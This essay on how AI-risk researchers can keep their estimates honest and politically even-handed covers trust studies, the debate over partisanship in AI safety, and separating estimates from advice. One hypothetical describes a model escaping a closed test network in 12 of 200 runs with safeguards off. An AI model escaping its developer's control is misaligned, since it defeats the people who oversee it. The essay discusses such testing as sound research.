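The last step is the party-swap test, which the academy's case illustrates. The academy objected publicly when Florida ordered schools to open regardless of local infections. By late August, every county in Maryland had chosen fully remote teaching, although the share of the state's COVID-19 tests coming back positive had fallen to about 3%, below the 5% threshold that health agencies recommended for reopening. Those counties also departed from the academy's guidance, but in the opposite direction. To pass the test, the academy would have had to object to the Maryland counties' decisions as publicly as it had to Florida's order.

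Suppose an AI researcher tests whether a model can break out of a closed computer network. It gets out in 12 of 200 runs with its safeguards switched off, and in none of 200 runs with them on. From this and other evidence, she estimates an 8% chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control before 2030.

A Democratic senator announces that "AI is already escaping in 6% of cases." The researcher replies the next day:

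> The 6% comes from a test network with the safeguards off, and the true rate in those conditions could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. With the safeguards on, we saw no escapes in 200 runs. Our estimate of a real escape before 2030 is still 8%.

A week later a Republican senator cites the same study as proof that "the safeguards work and the danger is a hoax." She replies:

> We saw no escapes in 200 runs with the safeguards on, but that doesn't rule out a true rate as high as 1.5%. With the safeguards off, the model escaped in 6% of runs. We still estimate an 8% chance of a real escape before 2030.

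Both replies give the same results and the same estimate, and each begins with the fact the senator left out. She then tests them by imagining the parties swapped. Would she have answered a Republican who exaggerated the 6%, as Josh Hawley plausibly might, or let it pass because she was glad to have a Republican on her side? Would she have used the same tone with a Democrat who called the danger a hoax? If she published the first reply on her website and gave the second only to a reporter who asked, she has already failed the test, even though both replies are accurate.

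She can pass it while correcting one party more often than the other. If one party misquotes the study five times and the other once, she should issue five corrections to the first and one to the second. This will be easier to defend if she adopts a rule in advance, such as replying within two working days to any member of Congress who changes a number or drops a condition, and keeps a public list of the replies.

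Suppose an outside team then discovers that a setup error gave the model extra access in four of the 12 escapes. The rate with the safeguards off falls to 4%, and she lowers her estimate from 8% to 7%. The Republican senator will probably claim that she has come around to his view. She should still publish the new estimate, with the date and the reason, as she would have if the error had hidden four escapes and her estimate had gone up.

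## Speaking in public and taking political sides

A researcher can't stop senators from quoting her, but she can decide whether to endorse a candidate, post about elections or campaign for a bill. Several experiments have measured how much public trust scientists lose by making such choices. None measured whether the scientists' claims were accurate, and a scientist can lose trust by telling the truth or gain it by shifting an estimate toward what the audience already believes.

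### The Nature endorsement

In October 2020 the scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. A random half saw a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated Nature 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. A drop of 0.85 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 20th percentile. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, but only by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations on the same two questions. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin,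 2024) confirmed the loss of trust in Nature but found weaker evidence of a loss for scientists in general.

Zhang also offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who hadn't seen the endorsement asked for Nature's article, compared with 22.9% of those who had. Those who passed over Nature could choose an article from the Mayo Clinic or a news site instead, so they may still have gotten the information.

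The endorsement achieved very little. Biden supporters' trust in Nature rose slightly on one of the two questions. Neither Biden supporters nor Trump supporters detectably changed their view of which candidate handled the pandemic or used science better, although Nature had emphasized both subjects. But the study took place nine months after the election, and the same message might have persuaded more people before the vote. Nature's editors responded that they would still endorse candidates when the occasion demanded it.

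Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in Nature as those who felt sure it had made one. An organization that people consider neutral therefore risks losing the most trust. Zhang showed people one message about one journal and didn't follow up, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The experiment also can't show whether Biden supporters would have lost trust in Nature if it had endorsed Trump, or whether Nature could have lost less trust by criticizing Trump's record without endorsing his opponent.

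### Political posts by individual scientists

*Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) analyzed the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. It found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American Twitter users.

They then invented profiles of scientists, each with a short biography and a real political or neutral post, and asked about 1,700 Americans to rate them. A second sample of 2,000 gave nearly the same results. Alabrese and colleagues put the total number of respondents at 4,000 in a 2025 version of the paper. Respondents found the neutral scientist most credible on average. The table shows the credibility of each scientist with a political post relative to the neutral one.

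| Scientist's profile | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | 11% lower | About the same | 26% lower |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% lower | About the same | 16% lower |
| Moderate Republican | 9% lower | 18% lower | 3% higher |
| Strong Republican | 39% lower | 60% lower | 12% lower |

These results fit the theory in *Explaining polarized trust in scientists* (Altenmuller et al., 2024) that people trust scientists whose politics seem to match their own. The theory doesn't explain why Republicans also marked down the strongly Republican scientist. Each profile relied on a single real post, and the strongly Republican one may have been more extreme than its Democratic counterpart or looked less scientific. The gap between 39% and 11% is therefore a poor measure of bias against Republicans.

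A smaller test with 135 journalists found a similar pattern. They rated the strongly Republican scientist 33% less credible than the neutral one, and the strongly Democratic scientist 5% less credible, which was not statistically significant. Most of the journalists were liberal. The conservative ones gave the Democratic scientist and their research lower ratings. On average, the journalists were also 40% less willing to feature an opinion piece by the Republican. If journalists treat AI researchers the same way, the experts the public hears from will look more Democratic than the field is.

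Scientists can't avoid this loss of credibility just by sticking to their specialty. Alabrese and colleagues found no sign that respondents were more forgiving when a post matched the scientist's discipline. In another test, Republicans found economists less credible when they shared research that seemed to favor the other side, even when the economists gave no hint of their politics. A new estimate of AI risk might now get the same reaction.

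Scientists may also overestimate the penalty for sharing political views. The researchers surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiment had found, and many said they hesitated to share political views online. Scientists who overestimate the penalty may also keep quiet about a finding they could have published with little harm to themselves.

### Why trust is a poor guide to accuracy

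Vukašin Gligorić, Gerben van Kleef and Bastiaan Rutjens surveyed 7,800 Americans for *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025) and found that liberals trusted most kinds of scientists more than conservatives did. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results. The team also tried five short ways of raising conservatives' trust, and none worked. According to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*, these included presenting conservative scientists and findings that fit conservative beliefs. In the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025), Rutjens called for stronger measures that show people what science can do for them personally.

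An AI panel should therefore recruit conservatives to improve its judgment, and not expect their names alone to win over conservative readers. In Zhang's experiment, one message badly damaged Nature's reputation, but trust in scientists as a whole barely changed either, so the result doesn't show that trust is easier to destroy than to build.

*Larregue's Critique of Cofnas et al. (2017)* reports that the share of conservatives with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community fell from 49% in 1974 to 38% in 2010, while the share of liberals rose from 48% to 50%. Nathan Cofnas and his colleagues suggest that liberal activism by scientific institutions may have caused the decline among conservatives. That is plausible, and Zhang's results show how it could happen. But moderates also lost confidence over the same period, and a trend in polls can't separate the effect of activism from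 everything else that changed.

Distrusting scientists because of their politics would be reasonable if politics predicted bad science. *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* describes a check of psychology papers in which liberal-leaning findings replicated as well as conservative-leaning ones. Readers who dismiss findings from the other side may therefore be rejecting good evidence. However, the check covered only questions that psychologists had chosen to study, so it can't rule out the kind of partisan error that economists made in forecasting growth.

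### The argument over partisanship in AI safety

People who want stronger AI rules disagree about whether to side with a party. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues for staying out of party politics as far as possible. The post accepts that asking governments for treaties or limits on computing power is political, but argues that researchers who also comment on housing, immigration or the Middle East drive away people who might have agreed with them about AI. It gives the example of an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, but whose viewers start to doubt the warning because the astronomer keeps posting about zoning reform between television appearances.

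The main cautionary example in *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* is climate change, which became a left-wing cause in the United States despite a message meant for everyone. "A polarized issue is a stalled issue," the post says. The version on the mirror site GreaterWrong includes a proposed rule that safety organizations should endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety itself.

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, LessWrong user garrison (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that when a politician adopts a popular issue, the politician looks better and the issue looks no worse. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because both were unpopular. Republican attacks on Joe Biden's border policy did not make him want a looser one. When Bernie Sanders publicly opposed Flock, which sells license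 plate cameras, many people on the right agreed with him while insulting him. garrison also favors funding right-wing groups that worry about AI, so the two views differ less about outreach than about whether open partisanship does harm.

These examples are weak evidence because garrison picked them after seeing how they turned out, and because other causes contributed. For example, Trump paused many of his tariffs in April 2025 after stocks and bonds fell sharply. Slowing AI would probably push stocks down, which garrison concedes will make Trump very hard to persuade.

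Examples on the other side are just as easy to find. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Border policy offers evidence for both sides. Criticism may have pushed Biden toward tighter rules, but in February 2024 Senate Republicans blocked a bipartisan border bill after Trump told them to reject it. A fair test would take every proposal above some level of public support, say 70%, and compare how often Congress passed those with and without a party label.

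Part of the disagreement is about who has to be persuaded. A president can change his mind alone, and garrison is mainly thinking of Trump. But passing a law through Congress takes votes from both parties. Even if all 56 Democratic senators in the next Congress vote together, they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 32 House Republicans. Republicans who fear looking like Democrats could block a law that most of their own voters want.

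The other question is whether a party label makes an issue less popular, and here the evidence somewhat favors garrison. Democrats in Congress have adopted the case against data centers, yet Republican areas voted against building them about as often as Democratic areas did. In Zhang's experiment, reminding people that Nature had endorsed Biden lowered their trust in the journal but did not detectably change their belief in human-caused climate change, even though they had just read a quotation attributed to Nature.

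That loss harms a politician less than it harms an expert, because supporters expect politicians to take sides. An expert's estimate is useful only if people on both sides will consider it. So garrison and the earlier post may both be right, garrison that politicians should fight openly over AI and the post that the people who estimate the risk should stay out of elections.

Staying out of party politics won't stop opponents from applying a party label. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of social media accounts accusing people who warn about AI of promoting left-wing or globalist agendas. Johnston runs a campaign group critical of AI companies and is not a neutral source, but opponents can make such accusations even when there has been no endorsement. Avoiding endorsements at least gives them less evidence to cite.

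### A statement that opposed camps could sign

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that serve the company, and racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers within a week.

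The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signers a "rare coalition," which is fair. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI, signed alongside Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who wants to halt it. Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, also signed. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributes this range of signers to vague wording. Verdon worries that Anthropic will lock competitors into safety requirements, while many other signers think the requirements are too weak.

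Nobody had to change an estimate to sign the statement. It says that Anthropic warns of AI escaping human control, but it doesn't say how likely that is or ask for any particular law. It shows that people with opposed views of the danger can agree about a company's conduct, and that a coalition can avoid shading estimates by leaving probabilities out. But the number of signers isn't evidence of how great the danger is, and the coalition would probably split over the first bill that mentioned a pause.

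The AI researcher Nathan Lambert shared part of the criticism but did not sign because he found the wording too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote that many safety groups agreed privately but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding." If so, these groups censored themselves because of a company rather than a political party. But the claim comes from the organizer, Dellinger names none of the groups, and some of them may only have been declining politely.

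### Three choices that people confuse

An expert who speaks in public makes three separate choices: which policy to support, which arguments to stress for an audience, and what probability to state. Values and a policy's downsides can properly affect which policy the expert supports, and the audience's interests can affect which arguments the expert stresses. Only evidence should affect the stated probability, but in practice the other two choices often influence it.

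Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 at 6%. The accident would cost $100 billion, and a testing law would cost $4 billion and halve the chance of an accident. The law's expected benefit is 6% × ½ × $100 billion, or $3 billion, which is less than its cost. The benefit would exceed the cost only if the researcher's estimate were above 8%.

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of serious AI accidents at 6%, which she thinks is too low to justify a law requiring safety tests. She supports the law anyway because the tests would also catch smaller problems. At a hearing, she could easily say "around 10%" and make the case in one sentence. A colleague who believes 10% but dislikes regulation has a similar incentive to say 5%. Both could defend their numbers as rough, and neither would feel they were lying. The honest course for her is to say 6%, admit that serious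 accidents alone don't justify the law, and argue for it because of the smaller problems the tests would catch.

An expert's choice of arguments can mislead listeners more subtly. Suppose 4 points of her 6% risk estimate come from companies cutting corners and 2 points from foreign spies stealing a model. She might reasonably talk about the companies to a progressive audience and the spies to a conservative one. But if she talks only about spies and then gives the total of 6%, her listeners will think the risk from theft is three times as high as she believes. She should give the figure for the risk she has described, and then the total.

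A campaign may choose arguments because they are popular. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, for example, recommends a broad coalition built on public anger at AI executives. That may be good politics, since more people resent billionaires than follow debates about superintelligence. But a researcher who spends a year addressing angry crowds may start to feel that their anger is evidence that AI will escape control, which it is not.

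Experimental evidence supports this worry. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions, which assign speakers to a side at random. The speakers came to believe factual claims that favored their assigned side, and neither an hour of hearing the opposing arguments nor larger rewards for accuracy removed the effect. Unlike the debaters, a researcher who campaigns for a bill has usually chosen her side, so her opinion favored that side even before she began campaigning.

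An expert can protect her estimate by recording it before she decides which policy to support or accepts an invitation to speak. She should then state it to every audience in the same words, including the number and the deadline. If she would give a Democratic club and a Republican club different probabilities in the same week, her policy choice or her decision to speak has affected her estimate.

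### Separating findings from recommendations

The simplest safeguard is to publish the estimate and the policy advice in separate documents, a few weeks apart, though this probably won't win much trust. Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, showed 1,526 Americans a social media post about a study of face masks. Half saw a version that added the study's recommendation that everyone start wearing masks. The addition made no overall difference to trust in the scientist, the research or science in general.

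Liberals may have trusted the post's author more when the post included the recommendation, and conservatives more when it didn't (p = 0.04). But this was one of five such comparisons, and five independent tests would produce at least one result this strong by chance about 20% of the time. People had also been arguing about masks for more than two years, so one more post was unlikely to change many minds.

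An earlier experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues also found that a climate scientist could support specific policies with little loss of credibility, except when the policy was more nuclear power. In *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, Zhang cites such research to argue that scientists need not withdraw from an issue whenever it becomes polarized. Supporting a bill seems to damage credibility much less than supporting a candidate, though this comparison relies on different experiments on different subjects.

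The better reason to publish an estimate separately from policy recommendations is that it fixes the estimate before the argument over policy begins, and lets readers accept one without the other. The weakness is that the same person writes both, and she already knows what she hopes to recommend while she works on the estimate.

Having different staff assess risks and decide policy reduces that temptation. After the mad cow crisis, the European Union set up its food safety authority in 2002 to assess risks, and left decisions about bans and limits to the European Commission and national governments. This arrangement costs more, and the assessors may answer the wrong question. An AI team might estimate the chance of an accident when legislators need to know how much a testing law would reduce it. A committee of the US National Research Council recommended in 1983 that agencies keep risk assessment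 distinct from policy decisions, but for similar reasons it advised against moving the two into separate organizations.

Two teams can also share a director and donors. The Center for AI Safety does research and led the campaign against Anthropic. Even if different employees did the two jobs, readers would have reason to scrutinize any test of Anthropic's models the center published.

A stronger objection is that silence on policy is a political act. If a researcher publishes a 6% estimate and says nothing about what to do, existing law stays in place and lobbyists interpret the number for her. A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argued that the movement's aversion to the left encouraged safety-minded people to join AI companies and help them race. Another replied that most employees there are apolitical and just like the work. Neither offered data, but the first commenter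 is right that keeping a distance from a party has consequences.

The objection shows that no expert can be perfectly neutral, but not that every expert must campaign. The researcher can publish her 6% estimate alongside the 8% threshold at which the testing law's benefits would equal its costs, and list the assumed costs so that others can change them. Legislators can then see what the estimate implies without being told how to vote. If she thinks the danger is too great for such restraint, she can campaign, disclose that she is doing so, and let a colleague who isn't campaigning produce the next estimate.
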